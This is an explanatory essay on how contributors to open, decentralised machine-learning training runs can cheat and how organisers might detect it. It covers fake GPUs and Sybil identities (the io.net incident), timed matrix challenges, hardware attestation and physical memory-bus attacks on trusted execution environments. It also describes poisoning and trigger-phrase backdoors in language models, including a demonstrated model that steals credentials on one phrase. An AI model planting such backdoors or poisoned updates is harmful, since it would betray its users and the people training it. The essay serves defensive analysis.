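# Fake hardware and data poisoning in open machine-learning training: the attacks and the defences

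## How open training runs work and where a contributor can cheat

An open training run trains one shared machine-learning model on computers owned by many parties who do not trust one another. Its contributors are the people and machines that supply the computation or the data. Some lend a gaming PC for free and others expect payment, and most work over ordinary internet connections, out of the organiser's sight. Low cost is a large part of the attraction. Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues (2021), in *Distributed Deep Learning in Open Collaborations*, priced a month on eight rented data-centre GPUs (the graphics processors that do most machine-learning arithmetic) at 16,898 dollars, and the organiser's share of a comparable volunteer set-up at 257 dollars. But the organiser has to build the model from numbers and text sent by strangers' machines, and much of that material is hard to check.

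### One step of training

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. A large language model has billions of them. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss is a number that measures how badly those predictions fit the text that actually follows, and training is a search for parameters that make the loss low.

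The search goes in small steps. The computer takes a batch of examples, runs the model forward to get predictions and a loss, then works backwards through the same calculation to find out, for each parameter, how much the loss would rise if that parameter rose a little. The full list of these sensitivities is the gradient. It has as many entries as the model has parameters, and since it points towards higher loss, the step goes the opposite way:

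$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \alpha\, g$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the parameters, $g$ for the gradient and $\alpha$ for the learning rate, a small number that sets the length of the step. Because a batch is only a sample of the data, two honest contributors with different batches get different gradients. An odd-looking gradient is therefore not by itself evidence of cheating.

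### Handing in updates

The most common way to share the work is data parallelism. Every contributor keeps a complete copy of the model and computes a gradient on its own share of the examples. The group then averages the gradients, and every copy takes the same step. The change that a contributor proposes is its update. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, write the step for a whole group as

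$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \alpha \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \Delta_k$$

with $K$ contributors, an update $\Delta_k$ from each, and a weight $w_k$ for how much that update counts. A dishonest contributor can reach the model only through its own $\Delta_k$, unless it also helps with the averaging.

The system that Diskin and colleagues built may give a dishonest contributor more ways to cheat than the older design, in which a central parameter server collects every gradient. In their system, volunteers' machines can divide that job. Each machine takes a fraction of the parameters, gathers that fraction of everybody's gradient and sends back the average. A machine could therefore return a false average even if its own gradient were honest. The machines also keep a running count, in a shared table, of the examples they have processed towards the next step, and a contributor could misreport that count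 too.

Exchanging gradients at every step soon becomes too much for a home connection. A single gradient for a model of ten billion parameters, at two bytes per entry, is 20 gigabytes. Recent runs therefore let each contributor train alone for many steps and hand in only the total change, which goes by the name of pseudo-gradient. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, define it for contributor $r$ in round $t$ as the shared parameters at the start minus the contributor's own parameters after $H$ local steps:

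$$\Delta_r^{(t)} = \theta^{(t)} - \theta_r^{(t,H)}$$

Contributors ran $H = 30$ local steps, each on 192 sequences of 2,048 tokens, so one pseudo-gradient summed up nearly 12 million tokens of training. They then sent only 64 of every 4,096 values, each rounded to two bits. This greatly reduces traffic but makes checking harder, because a checker receives only a compressed summary of thirty steps that nobody watched and has to redo all thirty to reproduce it.

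### Handing in the output of a slice

Data parallelism requires every contributor to hold the entire model. Long (2024) points out in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* that this rules out individuals once the model is large. Pipeline parallelism splits the model by layers, so each contributor holds only a slice. For example, the machine holding layers 9 to 16 receives layer 8's outputs, called activations, runs its own layers on them and passes the new activations on. In the backward pass, it receives the gradient of the loss with respect to its outputs, uses it to adjust its own layers, and sends the gradient with respect to its inputs to the previous machine. BigScience's *Petals* splits existing models in a similar way so that people can run and fine-tune them. Each user loads one part, and other people's computers serve the rest.

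Ryabinin and Gusev (2020), in *Towards Crowdsourced Training of Large Neural Networks using Decentralized Mixture-of-Experts*, organised training around the same two requests but divided the model differently. Their system, Learning@home, spreads small sub-networks called experts over volunteers' machines, and only a few experts process any given input. Each contributor updates its expert's parameters on its own machine. Other participants see the activations and gradients it returns and, occasionally, a saved copy of the expert, but they cannot watch the update being made. Ryabinin and Gusev warn that a single expert returning invalid numbers could spoil the whole network's output and, through the backward pass, poison its neighbours. Redundancy is a partial remedy because a bad expert directly affects only the inputs that pass through it, a protection that a plain pipeline with one machine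 per slice lacks.

### Handing in written answers

In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Volunteers can produce the attempts without computing a gradient. For the chess program Leela Chess Zero, volunteers' machines ran huge numbers of games in which the program played itself, and one central server did all the training. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) used decentralised reinforcement learning to train a language model that reasons in text. Its acknowledgements list outside contributors, mostly under pseudonyms.

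This kind of contributor cannot change the model's parameters directly and can only influence the data it learns from. People can read a written answer, unlike a list of activations, but they cannot tell from a fluent answer which model wrote it, or whether the contributor generated ten answers and sent the one they preferred.

### From volunteers to paid networks

Volunteer computing began with scientific problems that could be split into independent pieces. Projects such as SETI@home and Folding@home sent each home computer a self-contained job. A Folding@home computer, for example, simulated a protein for a set number of frames and returned the result. By March 2020 BOINC, a shared platform for projects of this kind, had over 790,000 active computers. MLC@Home applied the same approach to machine learning by having volunteers train many small, separate models. Training one large model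 can't be split into independent jobs in this way, because each step starts from the result of the last, and a bad result affects everything after it.

Ryabinin and Gusev tested Learning@home, an early attempt at the shared model, with artificial delays and on three rented cloud machines. A year later, Diskin and colleagues worked with actual volunteers to train sahajBERT, a Bengali language model of 17 million parameters, using Hivemind, a software library for averaging among peers. Forty people contributed time on 91 devices, and the run converged in eight days with help from 16 rented cloud GPUs. The model scored about 92% on a Bengali news-classification test, against 90% for a far larger model trained on 500 data-centre GPUs. Moderators kept a list of approved usernames, and a server checked each volunteer's identity before issuing a temporary signed pass to join. After that, the system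 treated every gradient as correct, as Long observes of this line of work.

Long argues that volunteers will not supply enough computing power. Folding@home peaked at 1.2 exaFLOPS (an exaFLOPS is a billion billion calculations a second), while the GPUs that Meta planned to own by the end of 2024 could in theory reach about 350. He concludes that large open runs must pay contributors, and he works at Pluralis, a company that wants to build such a network. According to Fair Observer's *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026), an advocate's opinion piece, Pluralis ran training for an eight-billion-parameter model in June 2026 on thousands of GPUs, including gaming cards.

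Whether a run pays its contributors is separate from whether anyone can join. A run is whitelisted if somebody vets the contributors first, and permissionless if anyone can join without approval. INTELLECT-1 was whitelisted. *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024) describes a ten-billion-parameter model that 30 independent providers trained, with up to 14 machines working at once on three continents. The survey *Beyond A Single AI Cluster* (2025) reasonably classifies it as community-driven training, but entry was restricted. Tom's Guide's *Is this the future of AI?* reported that users could join only by renting, through the organising company's own platform, GPUs that the company had selected. Contributors who rent machines chosen by the organiser have little chance to fake the hardware.

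Psyche is harder to classify. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI* presents it as infrastructure that lets anyone take part in training, yet Lidin and colleagues, in their 2026 report, list Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model trained on Psyche, as whitelisted. They have an interest in that label because they run a competing project, but a network built for open entry can still host a run limited to vetted members. Their own 2025 run, of a 1.2-billion-parameter model, was to their knowledge the first truly permissionless pre-training of a language model, and Covenant-72B repeated the approach with 72 billion parameters. New volunteer projects keep appearing. CrowdGPT's 2026 model card, *Crowd-v1*, offers an untrained network of about 657 million parameters (the card also gives 502 million) for participants to train together.

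### Free-riders and saboteurs

Paying contributors attracts people who do not care about the model. Volunteers had a weaker incentive to cheat, since the sahajBERT organisers published a leaderboard of who had processed the most examples. Free-riding means collecting rewards without doing the work. Lidin and colleagues (2025) describe two versions for data-parallel runs: a contributor copies somebody else's update and posts it before the deadline, or registers several times and sends the same update under each name. The second is a simple Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many. If the copied update is good, the model suffers little, but free-riders take rewards from the budget that honest contributors share.

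A saboteur wants to change the model and may be willing to spend money to do it. It can own the right hardware and process every example it receives, then add a small harmful change at the end. It can also train faithfully on text that somebody has tampered with. Corrupting a model through the data, updates or answers it learns from is called poisoning. Because a saboteur can do all the work it was assigned, showing that a contributor did its work is only weak evidence that it didn't poison the model.

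Free-riders and saboteurs call for different defences. Making cheating less profitable than working is enough to deter a free-rider. Suppose a check catches one fake update in ten, and a contributor who is caught loses more than it would save by faking ten rounds of work, perhaps out of a deposit it made on joining. Faking then loses money on average, so a rational free-rider will stop. The same check lets through nine out of ten of a saboteur's updates, and one may be enough to do the damage. Conversely, a training run that filters out only harmful updates will still pay free-riders for copies of good ones.

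Contributors can also perform real computation that produces nothing useful. Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* mentions a June 2026 preprint claiming that Pearl, a cryptocurrency network that advertised its mining as AI work, ran the equivalent of 320,000 gaming-class GPUs on random matrix arithmetic with no useful AI output. The claim is second-hand and concerns a mining network rather than a training run, but any scheme that pays for arithmetic alone could produce the same result.

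Some contributors do harm without meaning to. A graphics card can fail, and Lidin and colleagues add that contributors may send faulty updates in good faith while tinkering with their set-up to earn more. Researchers call a contributor Byzantine if it may send anything at all, whether through malice or fault, so people designing defences don't need to guess its intentions.

### Crude damage and backdoors

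A clumsy saboteur sends invalid numbers, noise, or an update so large that it swamps the average. Lidin and colleagues note that an oversized update can do damage even if the group includes it only once, before any scoring system can react. But the loss jumps, usually at once, so the organisers can discard the step and return to a saved copy of the model, losing some hours of work.

A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a rare phrase. Loss is a poor instrument for finding one, for a reason that fits on one line. If a fraction $p$ of the test text contains the trigger, the measured loss is

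$$L = (1-p)\,L_{\text{ordinary}} + p\,L_{\text{trigger}}$$

The attacker chooses the trigger and keeps it secret, so $p$ is almost certainly zero in the organiser's test set. The test then measures only the loss on ordinary text, which does not reveal the backdoor if the attacker leaves that loss unchanged or improves it by honest training. *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, a blog post by the developer slabb, describes a demonstration by the security company ProjectDiscovery on a seven-billion-parameter model. The model behaved normally on every request except those containing one trigger phrase, on which it stole login credentials. ProjectDiscovery had sole control of the model, unlike a contributor to an open run, so the demonstration shows how a backdoor behaves but not how easily a contributor could plant one.

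The table lists what a contributor submits and where a lie could be detected. A validator is a participant that checks or scores these submissions.

| What the contributor hands in | How it can fake or corrupt it | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| A gradient or pseudo-gradient | Copy another contributor's; train on less data than it claims; add a harmful change | A validator that tests the loss with and without the update, or redoes the work. The loss test misses copies and backdoors |
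| An average over part of the parameters | Return a false average | Anyone who has all the individual updates and repeats the sum |
| Activations and gradients from a slice of the model | Return noise; skip some of the computation; alter the slice itself | Neighbouring machines, for gross errors; otherwise only someone with the same slice and the same inputs |
| Written answers | Use a smaller, cheaper model; pick or write answers to steer the training | The central trainer, by scoring the answers and testing whether the current model would plausibly have written them |
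| Statements about itself: hardware, identity, number of examples | Make them up | An organiser who vets contributors or supplies the machines; in a permissionless run, a validator that finds a way to test the claim |

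## Fake GPUs and fake identities

A contributor can easily lie about its hardware. A program identifies a computer's graphics card through the computer's own software, and whoever controls that software can change what it reports. Virtualisation, which lets several programs share one card, can also make that card look like several. If the organiser pays for every card that connects, people have a reason to do this.

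### The io.net incident

In April 2024, suppliers faked GPUs on a large scale at io.net, a company that pools other people's GPUs and rents out their computing power. Io.net was not a training run, but it took hardware from strangers, as open training runs do. It rewarded suppliers for connecting GPUs, and suppliers also hoped for a share of a cryptocurrency token that the company had yet to launch. In an account quoted by the news site Chainspot, io.net's chief executive, Ahmad Shadid, wrote that users had begun to report people who sold virtualised GPUs and other services for faking cards.

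By Shadid's count, about 1.8 million fake GPUs tried to connect around 18 April. The figure counts attempts, not how many succeeded. The Block's *Solana-based DePIN io.net CEO claims network was attacked in detailed postmortem* reports that the company then spent several days separating real devices from fake ones. The company had announced on 18 April that it would exclude virtual GPUs, according to ABMedia's *io.net回應攻擊事件*, but the cheats kept finding new methods.

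Attackers also tampered with io.net's device records. Protos' *Solana project CEO says 'sybil attackers' gamed metric hoping for airdrop* reports that leaked user IDs let them display fake machines on the network's explorer, the public web page that lists its hardware. On 27 April Martin Shkreli, a former drug-company executive and a critic of io.net, posted four different figures for the number of GPUs it had: 7,648, 11,107, 69,415 and 564,306.

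After the company's security patches, io.net's system could not register a machine as running until its supplier had restarted and updated their software, so active connections fell from 600,000 to 10,000. The fall is a poor measure of the number of fakes, because honest suppliers who had not yet updated also disappeared from the count. Io.net had also run tests that marked 120,000 machines as verified, but cheats had manipulated that number too, and Shadid's final figure was about 12,000 real, active GPUs. All these totals are the company's own. Shkreli's hand count of 11,107 is close to Shadid's figure, but it also relied on the company's data, because he was counting entries on io.net's explorer.

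### Why counting heads fails

Shadid called the incident a Sybil attack. The term comes from Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002), which discusses networks that give the same task to several machines so that one bad machine can do no harm. That protection depends on the machines belonging to different people. In most open networks an identity is only a cryptographic key, and a program can make thousands of keys in moments.

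Suppose a training run has 100 honest contributors and an attacker registers 900 more names. The organiser sends each job to three contributors picked at random and accepts the majority's answer. The attacker then holds at least two of the three places with probability

$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 \approx 0.97$$

Votes, plain averages of updates and rewards paid per head all fail in the same way.

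Douceur showed how little an organiser can do about this without some central authority. Two strangers can prove directly that they are two only by doing something that one of them could not do alone, so the organiser has to test their resources: computing power, storage or bandwidth. But contributors are unequal. If the weakest machine the organiser wants to admit has resources $r$, an attacker with resources $R$ can pass as at least

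$$g = \frac{R}{r}$$

contributors (rounded down). A run that admits gaming cards capable of 10 teraflops (10 trillion operations a second) therefore lets the owner of one 100-teraflop card in ten times. Letting accepted members vouch for newcomers makes matters worse. Once an attacker controls as many accepted names as the rule requires vouchers, it can bring in as many more as it likes.

John Douceur's paper "The Sybil Attack" concludes that large networks need somebody to certify identities, and that some already depend on such a body without having planned to. For example, a network that identifies machines by internet address relies on whoever hands out the addresses. When chips sign a statement of their own identity, the manufacturer takes this role. Requiring a deposit for each identity doesn't limit how many someone can create, but it makes each one cost money.

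An organiser can also count measured work instead of names. Gonka, a network that runs a common test of computing capacity, gives each participant voting weight in proportion to the valid solutions it finds in a fixed period. Splitting one card among ten names then gains nothing, because the ten together find no more solutions than the card would under one name. A rich attacker can still buy a majority of the computing power, and the method works only if contributors can't fake the measurement.

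### A test against the clock

A timed challenge is a calculation that a card of the claimed class can finish before a deadline and a much weaker one can't. Matrix multiplication is a natural choice because it makes up most of the arithmetic in training. The challenge can run as follows:

1. The validator sends a fresh random seed, a short number from which both sides generate the same two matrices, $A$ and $B$, each with $n$ rows and $n$ columns. The contributor cannot start early, and nobody has to send the matrices themselves. With $n = 20{,}000$ and two bytes per entry, each would take up 800 megabytes.
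2. The contributor computes the product $C = AB$ and returns a hash of it before the deadline. A hash is a short string calculated from data, and in practice nobody can find different data with the same hash. The contributor has now committed itself to one version of $C$.
3. The validator picks a few rows at random and asks for them. The contributor sends the rows, with some intermediate hashes that tie each row to the commitment.
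4. The validator calculates the same rows and compares.

The full product has $n^2$ entries, and each takes about $2n$ operations:

$$2n^3 = 2 \times 20{,}000^3 = 1.6 \times 10^{13}$$

A 100-teraflop card does this in 0.16 seconds and a 10-teraflop card in 1.6 seconds. Computing one row takes only $2n^2 = 8 \times 10^8$ operations, 1/20,000 of the total, so the validator can be an ordinary computer.

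The contributor must commit before the validator chooses the rows, because a contributor that knew the choice would compute only those rows. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) uses the same order to check matrix products from an untrusted GPU. The verifier fixes the claimed product before it draws the random numbers for its check. Rounding differs slightly between cards, so the validator has to tolerate small differences when it compares rows. The hash needs no such tolerance, because the validator compares it only with the contributor's own numbers.

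If the deadline is half a second, the 10-teraflop card can finish about 31% of the rows and fill the others with noise, but the chance that five random rows all come from the finished part is about 0.3%. A smaller exaggeration succeeds, because any card above 32 teraflops can finish the whole product in time and pass as a 100-teraflop card. The organiser can't simply tighten the deadline, because it must also allow for generating the matrices, hashing the result and sending messages between continents, which may take longer than the multiplication. Larger matrices, or a chain of products in which each depends on the one before, make these delays matter less.

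Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, built a close relative of this test. Their aim was to let an outside party see whether powerful chips are busy with work they should not be doing. The challenger derives two matrices from a random value and a timestamp, times the reply, and checks the product by a method due to the mathematician Rusins Freivalds. It multiplies both sides by a random vector $v$ and tests whether

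$$Cv = A(Bv)$$

This takes three matrix-vector multiplications instead of one matrix-matrix multiplication. If the entries of $v$ are random zeros and ones, a wrong product passes each round at most half the time, so it would pass all five rounds that Monfared and colleagues ran at most one time in 32. Unlike the row check, the method uses every entry of $C$, which is awkward if $C$ is on a stranger's computer with a home internet connection.

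Monfared and colleagues tried the matrix puzzle on an H100, a data-centre GPU, with matrices 32,768 entries wide. Running language models on the same card visibly slowed the replies. They also tested memory, because a fast gaming card may have much less of it than a data-centre card. The card had to hold 60 gigabytes of random data and, when a challenge arrived, compute a hash that depended on it. Replies took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the computer's main memory instead of the card's own. The gap is clear, but they set no formal thresholds and give no rates of false alarms or missed cheats, which an organiser would need before refusing anyone payment.

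### What networks run

Io.net turned to proof of work, a puzzle that takes a lot of computation to solve and very little to check. In a post relayed by Coinlive, Shadid said that the company would verify every device this way and publish the logs. He also postponed the token.

The test runs hourly and requires each device to find a number that fits a set pattern, such as starting with a certain number of zeros. io.net also checks that the device has the memory it reported. Suppliers can expect a load of up to 15 minutes each hour.

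The time such a search takes depends heavily on luck. When Monfared and colleagues timed a similar puzzle, the solving times followed the exponential curve that theory predicts. On that curve, a card takes longer than its own average time in 37% of attempts, and a card ten times slower finishes within the faster card's average time in nearly 10%. One result is therefore weak evidence of a card's speed, and io.net warns suppliers that a correctly configured device may occasionally fail. Timing a matrix product of fixed size gives a steadier measurement.

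Chutes, a network on which anonymous contributors run AI models for customers, uses a timed chain of matrix multiplications, with the stated aim of stopping contributors from claiming a more powerful GPU than they have. Like io.net, Chutes therefore treats this fraud as a real threat. Its validator checks only diagonal slices of the matrices to reduce network traffic. The component is closed-source, and the assurance that it works comes from the operator.

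### Fingerprinting a card

Speed tests don't establish whether ten identities represent ten GPUs or one, and a hardware fingerprint would help with this. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, measured how long each of a GPU's processing units takes to fetch data from different regions of memory. The pattern of delays reflects the physical layout of the chip. On an RTX 5090 gaming card under full load for six hours, the typical variation was only 0.09 clock cycles, against an average delay of about 350. A simple classifier assigned all 358 processing units from two cards to the correct card.

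This is less impressive than it sounds, because the two cards were different products and could already be told apart by their number of processing units. An open run needs a way to distinguish two people who own the same popular model of card from one person using a single card twice, and for that Alpay and Alpay rely on earlier research. Their evidence on hardware class is more directly useful. Three generations of data-centre GPU showed three different memory layouts, so an old card relabelled as a newer one should be detectable.

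The scheme was designed for a customer who rents a GPU and runs the measuring program on it. In an open training run, the contributor controls the computer and could edit the program's output or send an old recording. The verifier checks a summary of the timings against its hashes, but invented timings can also have valid hashes. A matrix challenge is stronger against this kind of forgery, because the contributor can't produce the correct product of two fresh matrices without computing it.

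Monfared and colleagues propose a fingerprint based on rounding errors, which differ from one GPU model to another. It could reveal that a GPU is not the model it is claimed to be, but they acknowledge that it could not distinguish two cards of the same model.

### Passing the test and cheating anyway

A correct answer shows that some capable card did the calculation, but the contributor may not own that card. A seed is tiny and takes a fraction of a second to forward, so a contributor can send it to a rented GPU elsewhere and relay the reply. If the tests come at fixed times, it only has to rent the GPU for those minutes. Random timing means it has to keep one available all day, and a memory test like the one on the H100 keeps that card occupied between challenges. But the test data also takes memory away from honest training, because it fills 60 of the 80 gigabytes that an H100 usually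 has. Douceur saw the same drawback in storage tests, where a challenge that ties up most of a machine's storage leaves little room for its real work.

One GPU can also pass tests for many fake identities. A 100-teraflop GPU that takes 0.16 seconds per test could complete 22,500 tests an hour if they arrived one after another, enough to maintain 22,500 identities that are each checked hourly. Douceur proved that an organiser who tests newcomers at different times can end up accepting any number of identities from one machine. If all the tests arrive together with a half-second deadline, the 100-teraflop GPU can complete only three. Each identity also needs its own matrices, or one answer would work for all of them. In Gonka's test, participants compute during a shared "sprint", and each one's puzzle depends partly on its public key. Pausing a whole training run for half a second wastes almost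 no time, but pausing it for 15 minutes every hour would be hard to justify.

Finally, a contributor may own the card it claims but do no training with it. The cryptocurrency network Pearl illustrates this. A network can derive a proof of work from multiplying almost any matrices, including those used in training, with little extra computation. But the miner chooses the matrices, and random ones work just as well. According to Tom's Hardware, the 2026 preprint *The Usefulness Gap in Proof-of-Useful-Work* found that Pearl's protocol verifies the multiplication but not whether it came from an AI model. To find out whether contributors have trained anything, an organiser has to examine the updates or answers they submit.

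## Hardware attestation

A timed challenge can show that a fast card answered, but not what the card does at other times. Remote attestation is meant to show that as well. A chip signs a statement about which hardware and software are running, and somebody elsewhere checks it. If this works, an organiser can learn that a stranger's computer contains a particular model of GPU and is running the official training program unaltered.

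Hardware attestation comes from cloud computing, where customers want to keep their data secret from the company whose machines they rent. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) describes the hardware as separating the party that runs the chip, the party that secures it, and the party that controls the data. In an open training run, the contributor would run the chip, the manufacturer would secure it, and the organiser would control the computation.

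### From the chip to the verifier

Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, pieced together how this works on Nvidia's H100. Nvidia publishes few details, so they had to intercept much of the traffic between its software and the chip. The process relies on pairs of keys: a private key that makes signatures and a public key that anyone can use to check them. It goes roughly as follows:

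1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a private key into the GPU, different for every chip. Only a security processor inside the GPU can use it. Nvidia also issues a certificate confirming that the matching public key belongs to a real Nvidia GPU.
2. When the GPU starts, it checks Nvidia's signature on its firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip. It also calculates a hash of each component. These hashes are the "measurements".
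3. The verifier sends a fresh random number, which the signed report has to include. Without it, a contributor could record one good report and send it for ever.
4. The GPU signs its report, which on the H100 has 64 records of measurements. The signing key comes from a mixture of the chip's built-in secret and the firmware measurements, so altered firmware would produce a different key.
5. The verifier follows a chain of certificates from the signing key, through the chip's own identity, up to Nvidia's root certificate. It uses its own copy of the root, because the contributor's software might supply a false one, and asks an Nvidia server whether any certificate in the chain has been revoked.
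6. The verifier downloads the correct measurements for that firmware and driver from Nvidia and compares them with the report. A single mismatch means that the GPU fails.

GPU attestation shows that the GPU is genuine and has approved firmware. By itself, it doesn't show what program is using the GPU, because that program starts on the computer's main processor.

### Sealing off the rest of the computer

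A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area that even the computer's administrator can't read or alter through software. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, features of server processors, protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory with keys that the surrounding system never has. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the processor also signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch. An organiser could therefore publish one virtual machine containing the training program and refuse any contributor whose signed measurement differed.

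Nvidia's confidential computing extends the protected area to the GPU. The GPU stops the host computer from reading its protected memory, and it exchanges encrypted data with the virtual machine. *C8s* (2026), a design for running groups of such machines, explains that the GPU needs a processor with its own TEE to do this, and that trust in the arrangement starts from that processor.

The verifier must confirm that the CPU and GPU reports come from the same computer. Otherwise, a contributor could combine a real report from its own processor with a report from a GPU somewhere else. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a network that puts the Nvidia report inside the Intel TDX report. The program in the virtual machine checks the GPU, then writes the result into a field of the TDX report that is covered by the processor's signature.

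A training program could use the same field to connect its later work to the report. It would generate a new key pair inside the protected machine and keep the private key there. The processor would then sign

$$\big(m,\; h(\text{challenge},\ \text{GPU report},\ p)\big)$$

where $m$ is the measurement of the virtual machine, $h$ is a hash and $p$ is the new public key. From then on, the program would sign every update with its private key, and validators would reject updates without that signature. Without this link, a contributor could pass attestation on one machine and send updates from another.

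### What a valid report would prove

If the hardware worked as intended, a signature would prove that the official program had produced the update on a genuine chip. A contributor then couldn't copy somebody else's update, skip training steps, add a harmful change at the end or answer with a smaller model. One card also couldn't pass as ten, because every GPU has a unique identity.

The program can compare hashes to check that it has received the approved files, but an attestation report would not prove that those files are clean. If somebody poisoned them before approval, the hashes would still match and the program would train on them.

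The report also doesn't prove that the program is free of mistakes, because a program with a security hole still has a valid measurement. If a contributor uses a hole to take over the program an hour after it starts, the launch measurement stays the same, so a new report may not reveal the takeover.

The contributor still controls everything around the protected area and can disconnect the machine at any time, which the manufacturers don't claim to prevent. Gu and colleagues found a more worrying weakness in the traffic between the processor and the H100. Nvidia encrypts the contents of certain control commands but leaves most of the information about them readable and open to change, so an attacker might be able to reorder, repeat or drop commands. Gu and colleagues consider this a possible, partial loss of integrity and reported it to Nvidia. It may be a modest problem for a cloud customer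 worried about secrecy, but it matters more in a training run, where the main concern is that the computation is correct.

### Which machines qualify

*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists the H100 and B200 data-centre chips and the RTX Pro 6000 professional card as GPUs that support Nvidia's confidential computing. It does not list Nvidia's GeForce gaming cards, such as the RTX 5090.

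A volunteer would in effect need a server as well as a supported GPU. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) lists two further requirements for the H100: a processor with SEV-SNP or TDX, and suitable software to manage the virtual machines. Intel also requires at least eight memory modules to enable TDX, while an ordinary gaming PC has two or four.

The supported GPUs also differ in the protection they offer. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) notes that the H100 doesn't encrypt its own memory or NVLink, the fast connection between Nvidia GPUs. The newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200, encrypts both.

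### How much slower training becomes

Encryption takes time, and training on several GPUs involves a lot of traffic between them. Lee and colleagues studied data parallelism, with the GPUs passing pieces of the gradient around a ring at every step. Each time a piece moves, the sender encrypts it and the receiver decrypts it. If $n$ GPUs exchange their gradients in $k$ batches, the number of these operations for each GPU is

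$$4k(n-1)$$

GPT-2-XL, the largest language model in the study, needed 142 exchanges per step, or 1,704 operations with four GPUs. A small image-recognition network needed only five exchanges, or 60 operations.

On four GPUs, a training step took on average 8.68 times as long with protection as without it, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2-XL. Sending the gradients in fewer, larger batches cut that to about three times. On eight GPUs with the default batches, a step for GPT-2-XL took nearly 82 times as long.

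These figures probably overstate the slowdown on a current machine. Nvidia had not released drivers for protected training on several GPUs in one virtual machine, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own encryption software to imitate it. Its running times agreed with those of a real H100 to within 16%, but that test used only one GPU and so had no traffic between GPUs. Their GPT-2 models also processed only one example at a time on each GPU, so there was little computation relative to the encryption. The same set-up was only 21% slower when the model was divided between two GPUs in a different way.

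The slowdown affects an open run less than a data centre. A contributor with one GPU has no traffic between GPUs to encrypt. Contributors to Covenant-72B exchanged results only after 30 local steps, and a home connection would be the bottleneck anyway. Even the software that Lee and colleagues ran on the main processor could encrypt 1.82 gigabytes a second, almost 15 times what a one-gigabit internet line can carry. The slowdown matters most for contributors who bring a server full of GPUs, who are also the most likely to have hardware that qualifies.

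### Reading secrets off the memory bus

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that got past these protections with cheap equipment. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the computer's memory modules and their slots. The attacker has to open the machine to install the interposer.

The attacks exploit the way server processors encrypt memory. Write the encryption as

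$$c = E_K(a, x)$$

where $x$ is the data, $a$ is its address in memory, $K$ is the key and $c$ is the encrypted result. Nothing in this formula changes over time. If the processor writes the same data to the same address twice, an observer sees the same $c$ twice. The observer can't decrypt anything directly but can tell when a value comes back, and by collecting enough known examples can build a dictionary from encrypted values to real ones.

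WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, used such a dictionary against SGX, an older Intel TEE that protects single programs instead of whole virtual machines. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, tampered with the memory instead of only watching it. Its interposer maps two addresses to the same physical location, so the attacker can reach protected data through an address the processor doesn't guard. According to Intel, this let the researchers read and write SGX-protected memory at will, and either method can be used to target the keys that sign attestation reports. KU Leuven put the cost of its interposer at less than 50 euros.

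Both attacks worked on DDR4, an older type of memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) extended the passive method to DDR5, which current servers use. They built the equipment from second-hand parts for under 1,000 dollars, compared with an earlier estimate of around 170,000 dollars, and they say a hobbyist could do the same. The attack also requires control of the operating system, which the owner of a computer already has.

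Chuang and colleagues took a fully updated Intel server and extracted the key that certifies its report-signing keys. With that key, they could create their own signing keys and produce a valid-looking TDX report for any software, even with no protection running. On AMD's newest server processors, they extracted signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine, though not the attestation key. This attack would be enough to defeat the signed-update scheme described above, because the contributor could steal the program's private key and sign anything with it.

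Nvidia's attestation also failed, although nobody broke into a GPU. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, a press report on the attack, explains that Nvidia doesn't tie a GPU's report to a particular virtual machine. The main processor is supposed to supply that link. Chuang and colleagues could forge the processor's report, so they attached a genuine Nvidia report from a different computer and passed the combined check while running their work on unprotected hardware. Placing one report inside the other, as the decentralised compute network does, wouldn't prevent this, because the forged signature would cover both.

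### Why the owner is the problem

In a cloud data centre, an attacker who wants to fit an interposer has to get past locks, cameras and staff. The customer has to trust the cloud company's physical security, even if not its software. In an open run, the potential attacker owns the computer and can spend days modifying its hardware without anyone noticing.

The manufacturers don't promise to protect against physical attacks. Intel responded to WireTap and Battering RAM by saying that its memory encryption wasn't designed to stop attackers with physical access, as it had stated in 2021. It didn't plan to list either attack in the public catalogue of security flaws. Intel kept that position in *TEE.fail* (2025), its notice about the DDR5 attack. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD also treats physical attacks as out of scope and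 plans no mitigation.

These replies are defensible for products sold to data centres, but they mean that a permissionless run would rely on a guarantee nobody has given. Chuang and colleagues make the same complaint about cryptocurrency networks that let anyone's machine join, wherever it is, if it can show a trusted attestation.

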